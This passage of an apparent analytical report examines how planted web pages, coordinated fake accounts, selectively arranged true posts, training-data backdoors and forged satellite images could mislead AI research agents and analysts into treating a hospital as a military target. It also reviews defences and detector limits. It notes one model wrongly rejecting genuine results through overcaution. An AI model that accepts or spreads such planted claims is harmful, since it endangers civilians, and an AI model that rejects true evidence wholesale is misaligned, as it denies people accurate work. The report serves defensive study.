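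The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, and newer models may behave differently from those of 2025. The smaller effect is reassuring for well-covered subjects, where a chatbot can find many better sources, but less so for a provincial hospital near the front. Few outlets will have reported who came and went there last week, so a chatbot may find little to contradict a false article. Neither test involved a military system or a question about how a building was being used.

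### Ukraine's channels for public tips

Ukraine asks residents to report Russian troops, which gives Russia a reason to send false reports. One of the main channels is eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a Telegram chatbot that Ukraine's digital ministry launched in March 2022. Before sending a location, description or photograph, users must identify themselves through Diia, the government app for digital identity documents. The ministry added this check to keep out false reports from Russians and automated accounts.

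The check makes it much harder for one person to pose as three neighbours, but Diia confirms only who owns an account. A resident may misidentify a vehicle, work for Russia or send a report under threat, and soldiers in occupied territory may seize an unlocked phone.

Public accounts of eVorog describe the identity check in more detail than the false reports it is supposed to stop. No published figure seems to exist for how many tips are false, or how many false ones get through.

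### What the fakes claimed

Most of the fakes from the war with Iran showed victories and damage, such as a ruined radar, burning oil fields, a carrier in flames or missiles over Tel Aviv. Others showed American troops protesting against the war. None of the fakes that DW, AFP and The Decoder describe presented a civilian site as a military one.

In Ukraine, mismatched pictures were offered as proof that fighters were using the maternity hospital in Mariupol. In November 2023, during Israel's war in Gaza, a video spread of a woman who said that she was a nurse at al-Shifa hospital and that Hamas had taken it over. Israel's foreign ministry shared the video from its Arabic-language account and later deleted the post. Journalists who examined the video concluded that it was staged, but it is unclear who made it.

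Both examples supported what one side's officials were already saying about a hospital. Israel had publicly claimed that Hamas ran a command centre under al-Shifa before the video of the supposed nurse appeared, so the idea did not come from her. There is no public evidence that either fake helped select a target. They are better evidence that people fabricate material to justify attacks on hospitals than that an enemy can trick an army into attacking one.

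The scarcity of such examples is only weak evidence that few people try. Fact-checkers concentrate on fakes that reach a large audience, but a false report about the hospital would need to reach only a few analysts. Its author would also have good reason to avoid attention, because a widely shared claim would reach the patients' relatives and the hospital's doctors.

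## Experiments with planted pages and coordinated accounts

Fact-checkers can show that a picture is fake, but they can rarely find out whether an analyst believed it. Experimenters can at least test this when the analyst is software. Several research groups have planted false pages in the material that research agents read and counted how often the agents' reports repeated the false claims.

In most of these experiments, researchers give an agent an ordinary question and let it search the web. A program adds or alters an entry in the search results before they reach the agent, so nothing false appears on the public internet. As a control, the researchers ask the same question and leave the results unaltered.

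These experiments mainly test whether an agent accepts a false claim. The researchers usually put the false page where the agent will find it, and no drone crew or commander considers the claim afterwards. An attempt to make a real hospital look like a military target would therefore succeed much less often than the agents' error rates suggest.

### A single false document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 tasks from an existing benchmark to two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested on three language models. For each task they chose a false conclusion, confirmed by hand that it was false, and used a language model to write documents supporting it. None of the reports adopted a false conclusion when no documents were planted, but an average of 54.7 per cent did when one was.

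A report counted only if it presented the false conclusion as its own finding. A language model classified the reports, and its classifications matched the agreed verdict of two human readers for 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300.

The agents failed even though their language models could recognise the documents as false. Before the experiment, five models, including the three that later ran the agents, had looked up the claims in every document, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The same model could therefore reject a document when its only task was to check it, but rely on it when writing a long report. A military that tested its software only on spotting fake reports about hospitals might miss this weakness.

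The vetting may also have made the test easier for the agents. The researchers revised any document that even one model took to be true, so the test may have left out the most convincing forgeries.

Other experiments give very different rates. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) placed one unreliable website among real search results and reported a success rate of 90.5 per cent for the most vulnerable combination of model and search method. The test covered prompt injection and other risks as well as planted falsehoods.

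*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) found much lower rates. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked 13 language models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted pages promoting a particular product or service. The share of cases in which a model recommended the promoted option, averaged over six kinds of attack, ranged from 0.0 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash). A single page posing as an institution succeeded in 14.2 per cent of cases on average.

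Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. An agent choosing a product finds real pages about well-known alternatives, while an agent researching a narrow point may find little besides the planted document. Little is published about a provincial hospital, so researching one is closer to the second case.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often an agent's own searches would find an attacker's page, which neither of the experiments above did. They studied pages that anyone can write on, such as Reddit threads, and put 176 questions on 11 mostly consumer topics to three open-source agents. Whenever an agent's search returned a chosen page, a program added to it a short recommendation for something that did not exist, such as an invented restaurant.

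The agents retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. The invented name appeared in 38 to 51 per cent of the reports from those runs and in none of the reports from other runs, so the attack worked in about 22 to 37 per cent of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the 38 to 51 per cent as a share of generated reports without limiting it to runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page, which makes the attack look more reliable than it was.

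The attack's success also depended on the topic. For two groups of questions about dietary supplements, the searches rarely returned the same public pages, so there were almost no useful pages to alter. In a later, more varied test of 460 questions about medical supplements, one agent retrieved the altered material 21.5 per cent of the time and recommended an invented compound in 10 per cent of its reports.

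A provincial hospital may have no popular discussion page either. That would make it harder for an attacker to get a false claim in front of the agent, but if the agent did see the claim, it would have less information to weigh against it.

Commercial products differ in how much they rely on such pages. When Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to two of them, user-generated pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers did not attack either product, because that would have meant publishing false material on the real web.

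### Authority, format and timing

The supposed neighbours in the hospital example write short posts under unknown names. Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of source authority and document format separately. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0 per cent of reports when the documents came from invented high-authority institutions, and in 46.2 per cent when they came from low-authority ones. Format made a bigger difference. Documents written like research papers succeeded in 61.0 per cent of cases, blogs in 53.0, news articles in 44.0 and social-media posts in 37.5.

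Source authority had a greater effect on Gemini Deep Research. The success rate fell from 54 per cent for high-authority sources to 8 per cent for low-authority ones. Posts that carried a high-authority name still succeeded 28 per cent of the time.

The neighbours' posts would be weak in both respects, so their success rate would probably be lower than these figures. But a military agent that reads only a summary such as "local reporting" would not see the features that might have made it cautious.

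A false page's position in the search results hardly mattered in Zhu and colleagues' experiment or in Chen and colleagues', but its timing mattered a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues introduced the false documents before the research began, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5 per cent when they introduced them immediately before the agent wrote its report. An agent that continues its research after seeing the documents apparently has a chance to find contradicting evidence, or at least to give them less weight.

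The same pattern would be dangerous for an aid convoy, because a claim about a moving target almost always comes in late, when the agent has little research left to do.

The experiments also support the distinction between planted evidence and prompt injection. Chen and colleagues hid text in web pages that looked harmless to a human reader. On Gemini 3 Flash, instructions succeeded in 2.3 per cent of cases and statements worded as evidence in 18.2 per cent. Most of the other models resisted both, but the Gemini result suggests that teaching a model to ignore commands in web pages gives limited protection against false information.

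*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,520 offline runs in which research agents chose between options. The planted pages introduced an invented measure for comparing the options and contained no instructions. The attacker's choice became the top recommendation in 16 to 28 per cent of reports. Prompt injection with the same budget had almost no effect.

The equivalent in targeting would be a false description of what command posts look like. It need not mention the hospital, so someone checking claims about the hospital would not find it.

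### When several sources agree

In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, three of the ten search results came from the attacker but appeared unrelated. One might look like an institution, another like a news outlet and the third like a forum. This false consensus succeeded in 24.8 per cent of cases across the 13 models, compared with 14.2 per cent for a single result that looked like an institution. On Gemini 3 Flash, the false consensus succeeded in 72.7 per cent of cases.

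Three sources that cited each other did even better, averaging 37.2 per cent. The citations should have been a warning, because they showed that the later sources depended on the first.

The researchers then varied the number of sources on Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating one source two or three times made almost no difference. Adding sources that looked different raised the success rate from 39 per cent with one to 77 per cent with three. The model seems to have discounted obvious copies but treated disguised ones as independent sources. Anyone running several accounts as the hospital's neighbours would rely on this mistake.

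*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that influence one another. Six agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched and published on a small simulated web. One promoted a false claim, and the other five were not instructed to favour it.

The ten models in the study accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of 540 such claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds of searching and discussion, the acceptance rate among honest agents ranged from 33.7 to 96.0 per cent, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to which others.

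All the claims were about invented things, and the researchers had checked that the background pages did not mention them, so an agent looking for a second source could find no genuine page about them. The very high rates are therefore a better guide to what would happen with false claims about a new shelter than about an established hospital.

These experiments disagree about how much more an attacker gains from additional sources.

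| What the researchers added | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False documents, six open-source set-ups (Zhu and colleagues) | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| False documents, Gemini Deep Research (Zhu and colleagues) | 27% | – | 54% | 50–56% |
| Different-looking sources, Gemini 3 Flash (Chen and colleagues) | 39% | 55% | 77% | – |
| Fabricating agents facing five honest ones (Yu and colleagues) | 84.4% | – | – | 88.5% |

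Part of the disagreement comes from what each group added. Zhu and colleagues added more documents of the same type, all written like papers from high-authority institutions, while Chen and colleagues added different types of source. A second such paper may add little to the first, but a forum post that seems to confirm a news story looks like new evidence.

Yu and colleagues counted fabricating agents rather than false articles, and a single fabricating agent published a new article every round. Even with one fabricator, the simulated web soon held several false articles, and honest agents that accepted the claim wrote more. Each search returned only three results, so four extra fabricators could change little in what an honest agent read. Acceptance was also already so high that it had little room to rise.

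The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of documents. Both steep increases in the table were in Google's Gemini systems, and Chen and colleagues varied the number of sources only on the most vulnerable of their 13 models. None of the six open-source set-ups in Zhu and colleagues' experiment showed a steady rise. Testing the same documents on both groups of models would show which explanation is right. The results for the Gemini systems may be consistent with each other, because the increase in Gemini Deep Research stopped at three documents and Chen and colleagues tested no more than three.

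Requiring several sources gives weak protection on either set of results. If extra documents add little, the first is often enough to mislead, and if they add a lot, someone who can invent one witness can usually invent two more.

### True posts arranged to mislead

An attacker may not need to lie in any individual post. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built feeds from true tweets about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. A group of language models selected and arranged the material to suggest a false or unverified rumour, and several attacker-controlled accounts posted it. Another model, acting as a neutral analyst, read the feed, inferred what had happened, and then judged whether the rumour was true.

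One rumour held that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first person killed in the Charlie Hebdo attack, but the attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. The posts described his patrol nearby and called him the first to confront the attackers. No post said he died first, but the analyst inferred it from the sequence.

The analysts adopted the suggested rumour in an average of 74.4 per cent of cases across eight proprietary models and 70.6 per cent across six open-weight ones. Averages for individual models ranged from 42.4 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5 per cent for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Telling two models to reason step by step raised their acceptance of rumours about one event by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. These two results are too little evidence to conclude that better reasoning makes models easier to deceive.

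Hu and colleagues tried two ways of catching the mistake. In the first, five analysts read the same feed and the majority decided. In the second, another model acted as judge, with access to the posts and the analysts' reports. Both methods still endorsed the false rumour more than half the time, although the judge did slightly better. The five analysts all read the same arranged evidence, so their votes were no more independent than the posts. An army that ran five copies of its software on one feed would have the same problem.

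The main results include no comparison with an untouched feed. Some of the analysts might have accepted a rumour even if they had read the same tweets in their original order, or because the researchers asked them about it directly. A simpler version of the attack suggests that the arrangement of the tweets caused much of the effect. When a single model prepared the feed about Charlie Hebdo, the success rate was 26.8 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for the full group.

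Some posts may also not have been strictly true, because the method allowed ambiguous and generalised wording and used a language model to check whether a post had strayed too far from the facts.

Even so, the experiment shows that ordinary fact-checking can miss a feed that misleads by omission. Fuel trucks do arrive at the sixty-bed hospital, and officers may visit wounded soldiers there. An analyst who checked each report separately would find nothing wrong. The analyst would have to look for what the feed left out, such as the ambulances and ordinary patients that arrived on the same days.

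Attackers can also use other people's posts in this way. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites research in which carefully chosen comments from real users misled software that detects false news.

### Defences

Most of the defences in these experiments reduced the success rate, but none reliably stopped the attacks.

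| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify evidence before using it (Zhu and colleagues) | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the finished report (Zhu and colleagues) | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Both of these together (Zhu and colleagues) | 60–76% | 15–62% |
| Security instruction to question and compare sources (Chen and colleagues) | 17–31% | 6–25% |
| Reminder to think independently (Yu and colleagues) | 84.4% | 79.7% |
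| Labels on official sources (Yu and colleagues) | 84.4% | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim (Yu and colleagues) | 84.4% | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent (Yu and colleagues) | 84.4% | 27.8% |

Zhu and colleagues' two checks did not always work better together. With one language model, the rate was higher with both checks than with either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and accept it. It needed evidence that the attacker had not touched, as does an officer reviewing a strike.

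Correcting a specific falsehood worked better than general advice to be careful. But someone has to discover the false claim and know the truth, and the correction has to arrive before the strike. A hospital director might be able to send a correction within hours if the army had a channel to receive it. The World Central Kitchen case shows how such a message can fail to reach the people who need it.

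When Yu and colleagues removed the fabricating agent halfway through a trial, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points, because the false articles were still on the simulated web and the honest agents still had their memories. An army that exposed or silenced a network of fake accounts would therefore also have to find every report and target file that had relied on it.

#### Dropping public pages

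A simpler defence is to block pages that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, for one of their agents. The block removed the platforms they had attacked, and the average number of web pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The agent did not search for replacements.

Blocking lowered the reports' average score only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The researchers still write that blocking degrades the reports, and they point out that the scores mostly reflect how well the language model writes. The score might barely change even if blocking excluded the one resident who could explain why fuel trucks come to the hospital at night.

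The trade-off would also be different in a war. An agent answering a consumer question can often turn to professional reviews or official pages, but posts by the people inside a new shelter may be the only public evidence that it exists.

#### Looking for suspicious text

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the planted material. One common method flags text that a language model rates as improbable, because some older attacks inserted garbled strings of words. The planted recommendations were more fluent than the genuine posts around them, so a filter that removed the most improbable text would have removed genuine posts and left the recommendations in place.

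Comparing whole reports did not help either. The attack had changed only a sentence or two, so the attacked reports resembled the clean reports on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another.

Chen and colleagues had more success with a model that judged the content of the answers. It wasn't told whether an attack had taken place, and it gave answers an average credibility score of 0.79 out of 1 after failed attacks and 0.39 after successful ones. This looks more promising than checking style, but the judge may simply have given lower scores to answers that named unfamiliar brands. The models that had produced the answers rated their own deceived answers about technology products at 0.61 on average, roughly twice the outside judge's score, so a system that checks only its own conclusions could easily miss the deception.

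Luo and colleagues tried labeling material with its source. This did not make the reports worse, but attackers could get around it by using several websites, because the labels don't show that the same person runs those sites.

#### When caution goes too far

A model can also avoid deception by rejecting almost everything. In Chen and colleagues' main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product and often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated. In a smaller test, the researchers asked the models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real program for running AI assistants. With planted search results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on all ten times, while Claude refused every time. But with honest results, Claude wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases.

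Like an unfamiliar add-on, a newly opened shelter is absent from the model's training data, and the only evidence for it may be a few recent posts that agree with one another. An agent cautious enough to reject a false report of a command post might also reject a true report of a shelter. Tests of military software would therefore need to include true reports of new sites as well as false ones, so that a model could not score well by rejecting every report.

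### Training-data poisoning

In all the experiments so far, the false material reached the system while it was working on a question. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of material introduced earlier, during training. They mixed poisoned documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 of these documents were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase, in models of every size tested.

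The number needed to poison a model stayed roughly constant in this experiment, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, as might be expected, large models would be much harder to poison.

The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared, and otherwise they behaved normally. The experiment did not make them give false information about a place or misidentify hospitals as command posts. It also used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers left open whether more complex behaviour would be as easy to install.

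An analyst would notice gibberish immediately. Even a backdoor that produced a believable error would have to survive the developers' later training, and its trigger would have to appear in the material about the hospital. An attacker who can place text there could plant a false report instead.

### From product recommendations to targets

No agent in these experiments had to work out what a building was used for. Most of them answered research questions or recommended products, and the analysts in *Lying with Truths* judged old rumours. Recommending a restaurant that does not exist has few consequences, and a model might be more careful if the task made clear that people could die. The OpenClaw test offers a little support for this. When the researchers changed some of the requests so that the add-on would only read information, not act on it, Claude stopped wrongly dismissing the program.

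Military systems also have evidence that these agents lacked, such as drone video and intercepted calls, so the success rates for a well-known hospital should be much lower, unless the rumour also influences how the system describes the video.

Some of the protection seen in the laboratory would not carry over to a war. GPT-5.4-mini, which adopted the attacker's recommendation in only 0.8 per cent of cases, ran few searches and seems to have relied largely on what it had learned in training. That knowledge helps with well-known products but not with a school hall that became a shelter after the model's training ended.

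Even for ordinary commercial products, the evidence is incomplete. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that had carried out a full poisoning attack on a commercial research agent, from publishing the page to reading the final report. Zhu and colleagues came close with Gemini Deep Research, but they gave it the false documents directly. Many of the models in these experiments are also older or smaller than the best ones now available. Results differ so much between models that it is risky to apply any one figure to a military system.

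A more relevant experiment would give an agent a file on a real but harmless site, with public posts, images and a database entry, and ask what the site was for. The researchers could plant false posts in some files and leave others alone, then give the agent's reports to trained analysts with the usual amount of time to review them. This would show how often both the agent and the analysts accepted the falsehood, which an army can't learn from any of the present success rates.

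## Tests of forged satellite and aerial images

A false post about the sixty-bed hospital is more convincing with a picture of rocket launchers in the yard. The experiments with research agents used text, so they did not test whether software or an analyst would notice that such a picture was false. Other researchers have tested the detection of forged satellite and aerial images, but rarely the kind that would endanger a hospital.

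### How an overhead picture can mislead

An image generator can invent a whole scene. A forger can also alter a real picture, for example by adding a launcher to a car park or removing the red cross from a roof. Or the picture may be real but carry a false place or date, so that last year's photograph of a barracks passes for this morning's photograph of a hospital.

Comparing an image with maps and older pictures of the town would expose most invented scenes of the hospital, because the walls and roads would have to match. If launchers had been added to a real picture of the hospital, the comparison would show a difference only in the yard. It would show none in an old picture from a week when soldiers really were there. The Tehran Times image combined an alteration with a false location. Pictures of an aid convoy are harder to check against a map, because a stretch of road may contain few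 landmarks.

*Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), which describes fake images made for a nuclear-verification exercise, argues that the low resolution of satellite images makes forgeries easier to produce and to believe. Viewers also tend to trust satellite images because they know that real ones take a lot of effort and money to produce.

Most detection research concerns wholly generated scenes. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier datasets of fake overhead images. Four are suitable only for testing whether a program recognises an image as fake. The other two also mark the altered part of the image, but the larger one consists partly of forgeries that add nothing new to the scene, because software erased random patches and tried to restore the original content.

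The smaller collection comes from the same laboratory, Oak Ridge in the United States, and is closer to the hospital case. In *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) aimed for realism, so they placed objects such as buildings, cars and a helipad by hand in plausible places. This took so much work that the collection has only 30 altered pictures and 30 real ones. The paper reports no detector scores. None of the collections tests real pictures with false captions.

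### New generators and new sources

Detectors learn to recognise small traces that image generators leave. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SFNet* that some generators distort the finest detail when they enlarge an image internally, and that software can measure this distortion even if people cannot see it. But the traces differ between generators. Real overhead pictures also contain distortions that resemble forgery, because haze blurs them and the processing that fits them to a map can warp buildings and shadows. A detector may therefore learn the traits of one generator, or of one source of real pictures, instead of a general difference between real and fake.

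A detector can score well on familiar pictures and still have this problem. Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, reports 95.11 per cent accuracy for a vision transformer, a type of neural network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. An older type of network reached 87.02 per cent and sometimes mistook real deserts and cloudy stretches of ocean for fakes. But the training and test pictures came from the same two collections, and an older family of generators produced all the fakes in them.

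Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on each of those collections in turn and tested them on others. Average accuracy was 60 per cent for one training collection and 64 per cent for the other, where guessing would have given 50. One detector scored perfectly on the collection it was trained on but averaged 50 per cent on the others.

Their main experiment separates the effects of new generators and new real pictures. They trained the five detectors on 5,000 real pictures from three sources and 5,000 wholly generated ones from five generators. They then tested the detectors on the kinds of picture used in training, on fakes from three new generators, and finally on those same fakes alongside real pictures from three new sources.

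| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

UnivFD was weak from the start, and the other four detectors became much less accurate. The last column is the most relevant to war, because the forger chooses the generator and the army receives pictures from many places.

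Detection rates behind these averages varied widely between generators. DINOv3-sup, which had the best score in the hardest test, caught 324 of 333 fakes from one new generator but only 101 of 333 from a model designed to edit existing pictures. Co-SPY caught the most fakes from the editing model, 192, but wrongly flagged 272 of 333 real pictures from one of the new sources. Someone who wanted to show launchers at the real hospital would have reason to edit a real picture, so the detectors' weakness on the editing model matters more than their average scores.

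Detectors can raise many false alarms on a new source of pictures even when their training pictures came from the same satellites. The source on which Co-SPY failed so badly used the same four satellites as two of the three training sources, and it produced the most false alarms for four of the five detectors. Aerial photographs, which came from a different kind of platform, produced the fewest false alarms for all five. The real pictures that were hardest to classify correctly included cloudy scenes, low-contrast scenes and landscapes without buildings or trees. Raising the contrast reduced false alarms for two detectors but slightly increased them for DINOv3-sup.

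Training detectors on more images would not necessarily solve the problem. Detectors trained on a collection of a million images averaged 63 per cent when tested on other collections. Those trained on the Oak Ridge collection, which is about 2 per cent as large but more varied, averaged 71 per cent.

### Finding the altered part

When a program labels a picture of launchers at a hospital as fake, the launchers may still be real, because a newspaper may only have covered a street name or pasted in a label. The analyst needs to know which part of the picture somebody changed.

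Researchers often measure this with an F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that were altered with the share of altered pixels that the software marked. A perfect score is 1. Arndt and colleagues trained a program called TruFor on the older collection with the restored patches. It scored 0.951 on that collection and 0.266 on their own, which includes pasted and AI-painted objects.

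Training TruFor on the new collection raised its score there to 0.795. It did best on AI-painted content inserted into an otherwise untouched picture (0.890) and worst on objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture (0.641), probably because the copy has the same colours and camera noise as its surroundings. A single AI model made all the AI-painted edits in both training and testing, so the study doesn't show how far the score would fall on edits from another model.

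### Vision-language models

A military AI assistant that reads posts may also look at the attached pictures, probably using a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. In 2024 these models were poor at spotting fakes. *LOKI* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o correctly judged 63.4 per cent of images, compared with 80.1 per cent for people. GPT-4o did well on objects and landscapes but much worse on satellite pictures.

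GPT-4o's score rose to 80.8 per cent when the model could compare real and generated images and had to choose between them. An older picture of the hospital might help a model in a similar way, but the model could then mistake a real change in the yard for a forgery.

Newer models still have trouble with specialised images. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on forged academic images, and GPT-5.1 scored 48.80 per cent overall on detecting, explaining and locating forgeries. The best specialised detector told real images from fake ones 79.54 per cent of the time, but specialised programs were much worse at locating the alterations. The best overlap between the area they marked and the area actually altered was 30.09 per cent of the two areas combined.

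*ReAlign* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to the difficulty most detectors built on language models have in picking up the fine traces that generators leave. Models also sometimes cite innocent parts of a scene as evidence of tampering, according to *ForgeryVCR* (2026). For example, a model might call a genuine picture of the hospital fake because fuel trucks seem out of place there, and an analyst might accept the explanation because it sounds reasonable.

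Special training can help models detect edited images. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for correctly judging whether an ordinary photograph had been edited and for drawing a box around the edit. They scored it by multiplying its accuracy by the overlap between the marked and altered areas. Their model beat four other systems on all four test collections, but its training had included pictures from the same collections. *VendorBench-100* (2026) still calls the reliability of general models as detectors, without such training, an open question.

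### Intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute lesson on the flaws of AI-generated images, and then judged another 40. They had no time limit for each picture. Half the group saw the two sets in reverse order, so the researchers could compare judgments of the same pictures with and without training.

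The analysts' accuracy rose from 72 per cent to about 82 per cent after the lesson. Before it, they correctly identified about 78 per cent of the generated pictures but only 67 per cent of the real ones, and dismissed the other real ones as fake. Most of the improvement came from recognising real pictures. This is encouraging for a new shelter that depends on analysts believing a genuine photograph, because earlier training had often made people suspicious of everything.

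However, the pictures all showed people, and the clearest gain was on close portraits. Analysts can't use cues such as waxy skin and misshapen hands to judge an aerial image of a roof. The researchers tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, so the effect may fade. Professional experience seems to have given the analysts little advantage, since members of the public had scored about 75 per cent on the larger set that supplied most of these pictures.

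How well people spot fake images varies widely with the kind of picture. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants judged portraits correctly only 54 per cent of the time. The experiment does not show how well a trained imagery specialist would recognise launchers added to a satellite image of a hospital yard.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is forged, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real images. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are forged and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 real ones:

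95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

Only about 2 per cent of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be right. DINOv3-sup did worse in the hardest Oak Ridge test, catching 716 of 1,000 fakes and wrongly flagging 67 of 1,000 real pictures. If one picture in 1,000 were forged, about 1 per cent of DINOv3-sup's alarms would be right.

The alarm is still useful, because a flagged picture is nineteen times as likely to be forged as a picture chosen at random. An army could use it to decide which pictures a person should examine. Treating every flagged picture as fake would be dangerous, because the army would discard dozens of genuine pictures for each forgery, perhaps including the one that shows children in the shelter.

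The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common forgeries are. If one in ten pictures from a group of accounts were forged, about 68 per cent of the alarms would be correct. An analyst therefore needs some idea of where a picture came from to judge how much weight to give the detector's result.

If a second detector's mistakes were independent of the first's, alarms from both would raise the probability of forgery from 0.1 per cent to about 27 per cent. But Arndt and colleagues found that several detectors wrongly flagged the same low-contrast pictures, so agreement between detectors can mislead in the same way as agreement between accounts that one person runs.

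The absence of an alarm can also be very weak evidence that an image is unedited. If an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody used the editing model that DINOv3-sup usually missed, the absence of an alarm lowers that probability only to about 8 per cent.

### Signed records and watermarks

An analyst can check for evidence of where a picture came from instead of looking for signs of forgery. A signed provenance record lists a file's origin, the edits made to it and who vouches for this information. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program computes a short code from the file and compares it with the code in the record, then checks that the signature belongs to a trusted signer.

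If both checks succeed, the file has not changed since that signer approved it. A valid signature from a satellite company would be good evidence that the company released the picture. But an attacker who stole the company's signing key could sign a forgery that passes both checks.

A picture's provenance record is easily lost. A screenshot makes a new file without it, and social-media platforms can break it when they compress a picture. In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026), the check worked on 99.8 per cent of untouched files and on none that had been compressed or cropped. Because innocent copying removes the record, a missing record is not evidence that a picture is fake.

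A watermark is a signal that some AI generators hide in the pixels of the images they produce. If software detects the watermark, a generator that uses it almost certainly made all or part of the image. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot or compression that would destroy a signed record. A launcher cut from a real photograph and pasted into an image of the hospital yard would have no watermark, because no generator made it.

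Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva tested three watermarks with the detection software set to give one false alarm per 1,000 real items. The software detected 64 to 86 per cent of watermarked items after ordinary compression and cropping, but only 9 to 24 per cent after the researchers used known methods to remove the watermarks.

These figures need independent confirmation because the paper is an unreviewed preprint, its tests did not include overhead images, and it gives inconsistent counts of the items tested. The complete failure of the signed records is easier to trust, since any change to the file alters the code the check depends on.

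Neither method detects a false caption on a real picture. The signature covers the file, while the caption is usually in the post around it. There is no watermark to find, because no AI generator was involved. A forgery detector would correctly classify the picture as real, and an analyst who saw it pass every check might trust the caption more.

A signed record of where and when an image was taken could reveal a false place or date, if the record is still attached. Otherwise someone has to compare the buildings and roads with maps or other pictures, as the OSCE experts did for the maternity hospital in Mariupol. A false date is harder to catch when the place is right, because the landmarks match.

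### Looking again

A forged picture of a hospital doesn't change the hospital itself, so an army with its own satellites or drones can photograph the site again without first deciding whether the forgery is convincing.

After a minor earthquake in December 2025, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England. According to Kamali and colleagues, Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. The inspection didn't depend on anyone recognising the picture as fake.

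A second look at the hospital would be less conclusive than one at the broken bridge, because launchers can drive away. If the picture is dated yesterday, an empty yard today could mean either that the picture is forged or that the launchers have left. If the army had its own images of the yard from yesterday, they would settle the question. Otherwise it could watch the hospital for several days, and the delay would do little harm if the launchers were never there.

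An aid convoy may not give an army that much time. Some armies also have no satellites of their own and may have to buy images or take them from public sources. A supplier can withhold recent images, as Planet did during the war with Iran. A forged image would be most dangerous to an army in that position, because the army might have no newer image to compare it with.

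## Simulated targeting decisions by models and by people

An analyst who believes a forged picture of launchers in a hospital yard may still recommend watching the building instead of striking it. The danger to patients depends on how often planted evidence leads a system to classify the hospital as military, and how often the system then recommends a strike. The experiments with research agents measured something close to the first rate, but not the second.

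Suppose a model recommends striking 60 per cent of the sites it takes for command posts and 2 per cent of the sites it knows to be hospitals. If planted evidence convinces it in 30 per cent of cases, it will recommend striking far more hospitals:

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 2% = 19.4%

A careless model that recommends striking 20 per cent of known hospitals would recommend striking 32 per cent under the same deception. That is an increase of little more than half, whereas the careful model's rate rises almost tenfold. Training a model not to recommend strikes on hospitals protects them only while the model correctly identifies them.

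### Contradictory reports in WARBENCH

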